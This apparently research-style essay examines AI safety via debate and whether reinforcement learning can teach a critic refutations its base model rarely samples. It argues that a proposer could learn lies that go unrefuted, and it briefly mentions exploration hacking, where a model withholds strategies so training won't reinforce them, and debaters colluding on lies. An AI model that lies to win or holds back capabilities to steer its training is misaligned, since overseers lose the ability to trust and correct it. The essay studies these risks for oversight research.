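# Sampling lies and sampling refutations: debate training when reinforcement learning only reweights a model's existing answers

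## The debate game and the argument that honest play wins

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the copy that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to get around a limit of human feedback. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one and reward a robot for it. A long proof or a complicated plan is harder to judge, because the person may miss a subtle flaw and approve it. In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to point out that flaw. If the criticism is flawed, the first system can say so, and the exchange continues until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the person to settle. Researchers class debate under scalable oversight, the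 search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

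The judge is a human, or a weaker model that stands in for one. Training uses self-play, in which the model plays both sides and learns from the results, much as AlphaZero learned chess and Go. Nobody needs to run the debate after training. A user asks a question and takes the answer from step 2, so the method's success depends on which answers it teaches the model to give.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and a judge who stopped there would side with him because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

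This exchange leaves out a lot, such as the quality of Bali's beaches and the merits of Hawaii. The full case for the right answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, which is far too large to show anyone, so a debate follows one branch of it. The reason to trust that branch is that each debater had an incentive to steer towards the opponent's weakest point. A debater who abandons a line of argument therefore loses. If Alice had responded to "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

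The example is a poor guide to how strong debaters would behave. In a 2018 thread on the forum LessWrong, also titled *AI Safety via Debate*, Wei Dai asked why Alice would raise the passport when she knew Bob had a good reply. Irving conceded that the example was too simple.

Recent training experiments often use an asymmetric form of the game, in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this form to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward.) The same model played both roles under different prompts. The judge was a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the proposer should win. If six votes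 went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always sum to one, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. A longer variant lets the proposer answer the critique before the vote.

Assigning roles changes the debaters' incentives a little. In the 2018 game, both debaters may defend the same true answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the critic gains whenever the proposer loses, even if the proposer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this by letting the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, so that both can win or both can lose. This removes the pressure to attack correct answers, but it also gives up the zero-sum conflict that the original argument relies on. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding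 both debaters for apparent honesty but worried that they would collude on lies that fit together.

### The central claim

The argument that honest play wins depends on what Irving and colleagues present as their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A lie here is any false statement that a debater makes to win, whether or not the model represents it as false. They add that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

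Their own evidence comes from a game with handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image of a digit, and one commits to the correct label and the other to a false one. They then take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that receives no other input. Given six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a label and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest side's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4%.

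This is decent evidence that truth can have an advantage, but the debaters were unusual. They could not misreport a pixel, and they did not learn to debate. A search procedure chose each move after running 10,000 trial continuations, which it scored using the judge itself. The experiment therefore comes close to showing what happens when both sides play as well as possible, but it did not test debaters whose skill comes from training.

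### Why the theory reaches so far

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For a question q, suppose that the proposer makes one statement x, the critic makes one reply y, and H outputs 1 if the proposer wins. The proposer has a winning statement exactly when

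∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or, in words, there is an x such that for all y the judge accepts. If the formula is false, then for every x the proposer might choose there is some y that makes the judge reject it.

Each move extends what the same limited judge can settle. With no debaters, H can handle only the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. With one debater, H can check a solution that someone else found, which gives the class NP. Checking a sudoku solution, for example, is quicker than finding one. Adding a critic lets H settle claims that no good objection exists. Further moves add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

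Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle such large questions. Suppose the proposer claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The critic asks for the count in each half. The proposer has to keep the total at 26, so the count for at least one half must be wrong. The proposer might say there are 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. The critic picks the upper half and asks again. After about seven such steps a single number remains, perhaps 91, which the proposer has to call prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, sees that it isn't prime, and rules for the critic. The dispute takes about n steps for numbers up to 2ⁿ, so forty steps are enough for a range of a trillion.

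The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. The proposer states what the memory holds at the midpoint and at the end, the critic chooses the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A computation in polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but repeated halving reaches a single step in polynomially many rounds. This gives the theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

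Optimal play means that each debater uses the best statement that exists, not just the best it can find. In the prime game, the judge's task is trivial, but the critic's is hard. To know which half contains the extra prime, the critic must know the true count, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) operations. If the proposer always confined the error to one half, a critic who picked halves at random would catch the lie with a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computational power. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as only analogies, and they list unlimited debaters and error-free judges among the simplifications that better theory should remove.

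### The argument in four premises

Irving and colleagues do not number their premises, but the case for expecting honesty from debate training needs these four:

1. For every lie, there is a statement that exposes its flaw.
2. The judge, on reading that statement, accepts it as decisive. (A statement that satisfies both conditions is a refutation.)
3. The liar's opponent finds the refutation and uses it.
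4. Training reaches the equilibrium in which this happens.

If all four hold, a lie loses the debate, training punishes it, and the model learns to give true answers.

The first two premises concern the question and the judge. In the formal version, both hold because the judge, H, is chosen to be one that never makes a mistake. With human judges, both are open to doubt. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. A true objection counts as a refutation only if it persuades the judge.

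Premise 3 assumes what a trainer has to achieve. It states that a y exists, but a critic is guaranteed to find it only if the critic can search through every possible y, which the theorem's assumption of unlimited computing power allows. Outside the theorem, Irving and colleagues rely on the debaters being about equally strong. They acknowledge that a much stronger debater could get away with lies its opponent cannot expose, and they propose to match the two by using the same weights for both. Christiano was less comfortable with this in the LessWrong thread. He wrote that the same model plays both sides but in practice will have unequal abilities for different sides of an argument, so he did not count shared weights as a large advantage. That seems right. Shared weights guarantee equal knowledge and computing power, but inventing a plausible error and locating one are different tasks, and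 sharing weights does not make a model equally good at both.

Premise 4 appears in the 2018 paper as a hope. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues write that if the central claim is true, one can hope that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium of the game, and that some version of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights) will find an approximate equilibrium. They also describe how this could fail. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to practise on, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI post that introduced the work, Amodei and Irving write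 that there is "no guarantee that debate will arrive at optimal play".

It is also unclear whether nearly optimal play is nearly honest. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and they describe this hope as far from a solid argument.

Later theorists have tried to remove the assumption that debaters have unlimited computational power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), constructed debates in which the side with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even if it may use only strategies that run within a set time. Such results cover narrower classes of problem, partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are dishonest arguments that are easy to produce but that an equally capable opponent cannot efficiently refute. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How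 to Have a Sensitive Debate*, gave a protocol for problems that break into sub-claims without being too sensitive to any few of them. An honest proposer whose original claim is correct wins whatever the critic does, and if the claim is incorrect, a critic who follows the prescribed procedure wins with overwhelming probability whatever the proposer does. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best against every opponent, which is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium. For the problems these protocols cover, premise 3 no longer requires a critic of unlimited power. It still requires a language model that has learned the critic's strategy, which a proof that an efficient strategy exists does not guarantee.

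Debate training for language models uses reinforcement learning on sampled responses. The model receives a prompt, which for a critic contains the question and the proposer's answer, and generates several responses by drawing words according to its own probabilities. The judge scores each one. In a common form of the method, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and calls the difference the advantage. It then adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one critique out of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful critique has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the rest has −0.125. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) filters out such prompts. Kenton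 and colleagues apply the method to one turn of the debate at a time, holding the earlier turns fixed and sampling several versions of the chosen turn. In each case, only statements that the model has produced can receive rewards. If training can do no more than shift probability among these statements (an effect called sharpening), the critic gets no reward for a refutation that exists but never appears in a sample.

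## What training can change if it only reweights existing answers

Before reinforcement learning, the base model assigns each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π₀(y|x). Training changes these probabilities to π(y|x). Because they must still sum to one, a response can gain probability only if others lose it. Whether a critic can learn to produce a refutation depends on the refutation's probability under the base model and on how much training can raise it.

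### An exact definition of sharpening

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the function that computes its token probabilities never returns exactly zero. The base model therefore gives every finite text some probability, and any trained model is a reweighting of it. Defining sharpening as training that leaves impossible responses impossible would thus rule out almost nothing.

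A useful definition has to limit the size of the gains. Training sharpens by a factor of at most M if, for every prompt and response,

π(y|x) ≤ M · π₀(y|x)

Summing this inequality over a group of texts gives the same inequality for the group. Any particular 300-word critique is extremely improbable, even if it makes a point that the model often makes, so it is better to count all the texts that make the same point as one response. If the base model makes a point once in 10,000 samples and M is 100, the trained model makes it at most once in 100.

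How large M can get depends on how many responses the run samples. If training draws N responses to a prompt, a response with probability 1/N appears about once, and rewarding it might eventually make it almost certain, multiplying its probability by about N. Much rarer responses will probably never appear. The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens means that M is at most roughly the sampling budget.

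Two idealised methods show where such limits come from. One maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here r is the reward and β sets the price of moving. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the exact solution for a reward of their own, and it has the same form for any reward:

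π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β) and Z(x) is at least 1, so no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

The other method, best-of-n, draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It can only return a response it drew, and a response with probability p is among the n with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most np, so here M is n.

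Real training runs often have no KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets β to zero, and *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) drops the penalty because of findings that it hinders exploration. Without the penalty, the limit of exp(1/β) no longer applies, but a run still has to sample a response before it can reward it.

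### A common response and a rare one

Suppose the base model gives response A in one sample out of five and response B in one out of a billion. B is better. The judge gives it a reward of 1, gives A 0.6, and gives everything else 0. The formulas above lead to these probabilities:

| | Base model | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 0.02 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 20% | 99.0% | 29.2% | over 99.9999% |
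| Response B | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.7 million | 70.8% | 1 in 15.6 million |

With β = 0.1, B's probability rises by a factor of 270 but remains negligible, while the mediocre answer A becomes the dominant answer. With best-of-64, B's probability rises by a factor of 64.

The ideal policy does prefer B in the column for β = 0.02, where exp(1/β) is about 5 × 10²¹, too large to be a meaningful limit. But finding that policy requires knowing the reward of every response, and a training run can only get B's reward by sampling B. A run that draws a million responses to this prompt has a 0.1% chance of sampling B at all. If it never does, its data are the same as if B were worthless.

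Repeating the process doesn't remove the difficulty. Five rounds of best-of-64, each starting from the result of the last, could in principle multiply a probability by 64⁵, or just over a billion, but this only helps if B turns up in the first round. If the model learns from one best-of-64 draw on this prompt, B has a 1 in 15.6 million chance of turning up in that round.

### Three meanings of "the base model never says it"

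People who say that a base model never gives some answer may be making any of three claims, which differ a lot in strength: that the answer has zero probability, that it is too rare to appear within the sampling budget, or that no feasible course of training would make the model give it.

For the reason given above, a model rarely gives a response zero probability, but the sampling procedure can. Like many others, Chen and colleagues test their models with a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and discards the rest. A response that needs a discarded token then cannot appear, whatever probability the network gives it.

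Experiments can measure how rare a correct answer is only down to a certain level. If 256 samples contain no correct answer, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) sort problems by whether the model solves them in one attempt, solves them within K attempts or misses them in all K. They warn that these categories are observations under a limited sampling budget, not labels of what the model is capable of.

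Gradual training can make an answer common even if it starts out far too rare to sample. Suppose the answer takes five steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 2% of the time. The whole answer then has a probability of about 3 in a billion, so a run that trains only on this problem will almost certainly never sample it. If easier problems reward each step separately and training raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole answer appears 59% of the time. M is then nearly 200 million, although no stage of training needed a lucky sample. Whether this can happen depends on the other prompts in the training set and on whether a step learned on one problem carries over to the next.

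### How shared weights move responses that no one sampled

Carry-over is possible because a network doesn't store a separate number for each response. All its probabilities come from the same weights, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the others. Suppose a training step samples responses y₁ to y_G with advantages A₁ to A_G. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any response y to the same prompt changes by

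Δ log π(y|x) ≈ (α/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ⟨s(yᵢ), s(y)⟩

where α is the learning rate and s(y) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make y more likely. The product ⟨s(yᵢ), s(y)⟩ is positive if the same weight changes favour both responses. The formula follows from the one-step analysis of Kim and colleagues, and nothing in it requires y to be one of the samples. If training rewards a solution that checks its arithmetic, other solutions that check their arithmetic may become more likely too, including some that have never appeared.

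Training can selectively make a rare response more likely only if responses share weights. In a lookup table with an independent entry for each response, punishing eight wrong answers would free some probability, but most of it would go to answers that were already common, and a one-in-a-billion response would stay at about one in a billion.

Training can also make a correct answer less likely. Kim and colleagues define sharpening more narrowly than above, as an update that raises the probability of a likely correct response relative to a less likely correct one. If training keeps rewarding the usual method for a type of problem, an unusual but valid method can become less likely even if it never receives a bad reward.

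An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to isolating the helpful effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on about 7,500 problems with eight samples each. In one version, they updated the weights only on problems where all eight samples had failed. These problems had no correct samples to reinforce, so training could only make the wrong answers less likely. The trained model still solved more problems within 256 samples than the base model on two difficult benchmarks. When they updated only on problems with more successes, the number solved tended to fall, and it fell further as the successes increased.

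Whether a model can learn from a group of eight failures depends on the algorithm. In the standard form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward, such a group has no effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "optimization dead zone". Chen and colleagues avoided it by giving every failure a reward of −1 and not subtracting the average. Their result is weaker than it may seem, because eight failures in a row don't make a problem unsolvable. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 92% of groups.

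Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reports a less encouraging result from a small training run on physics problems with an eight-billion-parameter model. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. Yang also tried five ways of supplying the physical set-up of problems that the model almost never solved, but could not show that this helped on new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

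Liu and colleagues got an intermediate result using ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained models on logic questions that the model had got wrong at first but solved within eight further samples. This fixed more errors on test questions than training on a random selection of the model's correct responses, including errors on questions that all eight samples had missed, so skills seem to transfer a little beyond what the model can sample. But accuracy fell when they filled the same training budget with questions that sampling couldn't solve, using the correct answers from the dataset.

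### What the theory says about coverage

Theorists call the base model's probability on good responses its coverage. Much of the theory asks whether training can succeed without it.

Huang and colleagues popularised the word "sharpening" in this field, but they use it in a different sense, to describe self-improvement without outside feedback. The model scores its own responses, and training moves probability towards those with the highest scores. In their simplest case the score is the log-probability of the whole response, so a perfectly sharpened model would always give its single most likely text. Models choose one token at a time, and finding the most likely complete text is computationally hard in the worst case, although computing the probability of a given text is easy. Training can therefore bring out something that was already in the model but took a lot of computation to find.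 In a debate the reward comes from a judge, which may have information the debater lacks, so self-improvement in this sense is only a partial model of debate training.

Huang and colleagues analyze a method that draws many samples from a model, keeps the one the model itself scores highest and fine-tunes on it. They prove that this method is optimal in the worst case within their basic framework, although a variant that adjusts the number of samples as it goes can do better. The method works as long as the base model covers good responses well enough. A reinforcement learning method can succeed even without such coverage if it explores deliberately, seeking out responses whose value is uncertain.

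This seems to offer a way around the problem of response B, but the exploration has a cost. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of rewards that an algorithm needs from the number of samples that it has to draw. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the ideal policy and the base model:

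C = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

This is the smallest M that would let training reach the ideal policy. In the example above, C is about 270 for β = 0.1 and about 708 million for β = 0.02.

Foster and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any algorithm needs a number of samples, and therefore computing time, at least on the order of the smaller of C and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from partly trained models as well as the base model. The number of rewards doesn't need to grow with C, because an algorithm can choose which responses to have scored. But earlier exploration algorithms that reduce the number of rewards in this way have to optimise an objective for which no one knows an efficient method. Huang and colleagues assume exact optimisation, so their result is compatible with this one. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm,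 SpannerSampling, needs few rewards and also runs in polynomial time, but only if the base model has sufficient coverage.

The proof covers models in which training adjusts a linear layer on top of fixed features, roughly like a language model with all but its last layer frozen. Real training changes every layer, and the theorem doesn't establish how much that helps. It is also a worst-case result, so particular problems may be easier.

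Foster and colleagues also describe a case that needs far fewer samples. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that can return to a partial response and explore from there needs coverage only of individual tokens, not whole responses. Finding the five-step answer by sampling complete answers takes about 300 million attempts on average. If the algorithm could confirm each step before trying the next, it would need about 50 attempts per step, or 250 in all. Most current training gives one reward for the complete response, so it doesn't get this reduction.

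### Evidence that present training mostly sharpens

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems. When k is 1, the average measures reliability. When k is large, it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all. For instance, if each sample has a 1/8 chance of being correct, pass@256 is 1 to fourteen decimal places.

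Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found this pattern across several model families, several training algorithms, and problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when k was small, but fewer when k was large. They also found that the base models already produced the reasoning the trained models used. According to Yang's summary of their counts, only 0–1% of problems on two mathematics benchmarks were solved by the trained model but not the base model, with up to 1,024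 samples per problem.

In Chen and colleagues' own GRPO runs, pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems, pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 10.8%, while pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a drop of two problems.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school-level word problems that a small mathematics model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they drew 64 samples per problem from the base model, it solved all 29. This is good evidence for sharpening on those problems, but little evidence about rare answers. The base model got them right in 23.5% of single samples, so even eight samples were usually enough, and none of the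 29 was anything like response B.

Du and colleagues also examined the internal features of a related model and found that brief training mainly strengthened those connected with formatting, such as breaks between steps and markers around the answer. Strengthening these features by hand, without training, recovered about 80% of the gain.

Yang compared 20 released models with the models they had started from, drawing eight answers per problem, and split each improvement into three parts:

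- *Finishing* is the gain from answering before the token limit.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often after finishing.
- *Reach* is the gain on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus its score on problems where the trained model did the same.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The subtraction matters because either model can miss a problem in eight samples through bad luck. On the main physics set, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, only the trained model solved the problem in 392 cases, and only the starting model did in 457.

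Yang then checked 144 physics cases that looked like new abilities. Of the 121 taken at the 16,000-token limit, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts, another 22 disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and nine were differences in the form of the answer, which left three. Two of the other 23 cases also held up, for a total of five out of 144, or 3.5%.

Training can also take solutions away. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) follows one run over 150 problems, with 320 samples per problem at each checkpoint, and reports that the model solved 91 problems at step 50 but had lost 33 of them by step 275. Every problem it solved at step 275 had also been solved at step 50. Up to 2,048 further samples on each lost problem recovered none of them, while all 33 comparison problems were recovered within 64 samples. The comparison starts at step 50 and not at the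 base model, so it can't show whether the first 50 steps added anything. But it does show that sampling can find an answer early in training and fail to find it later, even with more attempts.

### Evidence that training can add solutions

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 hides real gains. They found that a noticeable share of the problems the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable early in training. As training went on, the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could previously solve, so pass@256 fell. They attribute this to updates on problems the model already solves some of the time. Once a problem has produced one success in eight samples, its pass@256 is already close to 1, and further training on it can only concentrate probability on the favoured solutions. When they put most of the weight on problems without any successes, pass@256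 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, and on the three other benchmarks it matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) supports this account with longer runs. Training with GRPO on hard problems alone, extended from 512 to 2,048 steps, steadily raised pass@128 on problems the base model had never solved. Pass@128 over the whole test set fell, mainly because the model lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before. *PRISM* (2026) reports a similar effect in code. During reinforcement learning, Granite-3.3, an eight-billion-parameter model, began to solve some prompts on which its pass rate had been zero.

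These results all rely on the base model scoring zero in a limited number of attempts, so some of the "new" solutions were probably just rare. The base model may have already produced others in a form that the checking program rejected. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines problems that a base model solves in at most 25 of 256 samples. For one of its two base models, part of the gain on many problems came from learning to finish with a final answer in the required box. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, which removes only some of this error.

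Several researchers have proposed longer training as a way past the base model's limits. Du and colleagues found some support for this when they continued a run for 2,000 steps beyond its apparent plateau. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even on a lenient count that ignored formatting. They call this a modest but real improvement in reasoning, but they don't show that the base model couldn't have sampled the same solutions. Among the models Yang compared, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to reach on a strict count (a rank correlation of 0.13). One of those models, ProRL v2, had prolonged training, and its whole gain on physics at its own token limit came from finishing within that limit.

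Cai and colleagues report a larger expansion from a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. They drew 256 samples per problem to find the edge of what the model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, ran GRPO and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. This is hard to count as a success for reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions put new text into the model from outside. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher's answers can expand what a model solves. Cai and colleagues add that very few such answers may be enough, if they concern problems the model can almost solve.

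Training on combinations of skills would be the closest real counterpart to the five-step example. Liu and colleagues cite synthetic experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2026) in which trained models combined skills in ways they had not seen before. With synthetic tasks, researchers know exactly which skills the model has had a chance to learn, which is impossible with a model trained on much of the internet. However, the component skills in these tasks are separated much more neatly than those in a real argument.

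The evidence fits the view that standard training mostly reweights a model's existing answers, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do nothing else. Gains beyond the base model's reach are small or disputed when training treats all problems alike. They are larger when researchers concentrate on problems at the edge of the model's ability, and larger still when a teacher helps. For a planned training run, which of these conditions applies matters more than which side of the general dispute is right.

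### From solving problems to refuting claims

Both sides have mostly tested small models on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Yang compared has 32 billion. A method's effect on a small mathematics model may not carry over to a much larger model trained on a wide range of tasks.

Checkable answers also distort pass@k when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing evenly at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real models don't guess evenly, but base models probably "solve" some problems at high k through luck, with faulty reasoning. This makes base models look more capable than they are and training look more like pure sharpening. Researchers who grade the reasoning as well as the answer have tended to reach more favourable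 conclusions about reinforcement learning.

The larger gap is that these studies measure how often a model solves a problem, whereas a critic has to find the flaw in a particular false claim and explain it in a way that the judge accepts. A model might be unable to solve a problem and still notice that step four of someone else's solution divides by zero. It might also solve the problem easily but fail to see where a plausible argument goes wrong. A model's pass@k on a problem therefore doesn't determine its chance of refuting a wrong answer to it. Experiments that train critics, or that let debaters choose the best of several sampled arguments, are more relevant here.

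Rewards can also be less reliable in debate than in mathematics. A program that checks a number gives every correct answer full marks, so a rare success has a good chance of being reinforced. A judge may fail to recognise a correct refutation. If it accepts only one in ten, a critic that produces a correct refutation once in 1,000 samples is rewarded for one only once in 10,000. A sampling budget large enough for a mathematics benchmark can then be too small for a debate, even if the base model is equally good at both.

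## The asymmetry between a sampled lie and a missing refutation

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. In the well-known programming book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary-search program correct and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program contains a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before the bug broke someone's program.

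The faulty line computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2, where low and high are the first and last positions still under consideration. Java stores these positions as whole numbers no greater than 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If a list has 1.5 billion entries, numbered from zero, and the item is in the upper half, the second step adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The sum exceeds the limit, so the computer stores −2,044,967,297, and the program crashes when it looks for an entry at a negative position. On lists of fewer than about a billion entries, the sum never gets that large and the program works.

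Suppose a proposer offers this code in a debate and says, "This code is correct." The refutation, a search for the last item in a list of 1.5 billion, is also short, and the judge can confirm it by adding two numbers. The critic needs only one failing case to show that a program is incorrect, as a binary-search quiz in Communications of the ACM points out, but it has to think of that case. A critic that tries lists of ten, a thousand and a million entries will find nothing wrong.

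For twenty years, very few human readers of Bentley's program could have supplied the refutation. A language model trained on Bloch's post, or one of its many retellings, can probably produce it in a few attempts. The code and the bug are the same in both cases, so whether a refutation can be sampled depends on the model, not the claim. This bug is now too well known to be the basis of a good lie. Flaws that nobody has written about are harder cases. Bloch's post itself contained one. His original fix for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard didn't guarantee, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

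### How many replies a refutation takes

The refutation rate, written ρ, is the probability that one sampled reply to a given lie is a refutation. It depends on the judge as well as the critic. If a critic samples k independent replies, the probability that at least one of them is a refutation is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

This is the pass@k calculation with a lie in place of a problem. For a 95% chance of at least one successful reply, the critic needs about 3/ρ replies, which is 59 if ρ is 5% and about 300,000 if ρ is 1 in 100,000.

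Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, estimates that 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, enough for its experiment on one question, cost about $500. At the same average price, 300,000 replies to one lie would cost about $2,900. A developer might pay that to check one important answer, but not to check every answer in a training run with thousands of questions.

### The argument

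Several parts of the argument have already been published. Irving and colleagues recognised that a debater might tell lies its opponent can't refute, and Foster and colleagues related how hard it is to find a good response to its probability under the base model. The closest published work is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards from strategies they never tried. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to provide a robust one.

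Buhl and colleagues mainly worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A critic might, for example, hold back a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The argument below doesn't need the critic to hold anything back. It appears to be unpublished as a whole, so it should be read as a derivation from published pieces, with four premises:

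1. Training can reward a refutation only after the critic samples it.
2. On some questions, the proposer can sample a lie whose refutation the critic can't sample.
3. Training moves the proposer towards such lies, because the proposer needs only one and the critic must answer whichever one it meets.
4. Without the refutation, the judge finds the lie at least as convincing as the truth.

If all four hold, training can settle on the lie even though a statement exists that would defeat it.

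The main initial reason to doubt the argument is that weights are shared, so practice refuting easy lies may teach a critic to refute hard ones in ways it has never sampled. Irving and colleagues expected self-play to provide this practice naturally, because a beginner only has to beat another beginner, and the task gets harder as its opponent improves. Suppose that learning to refute easy lies raises the refutation rate for a hard lie from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The critic would then find a refutation in about 6% of groups of 64 replies, and would probably succeed within about fifty groups.

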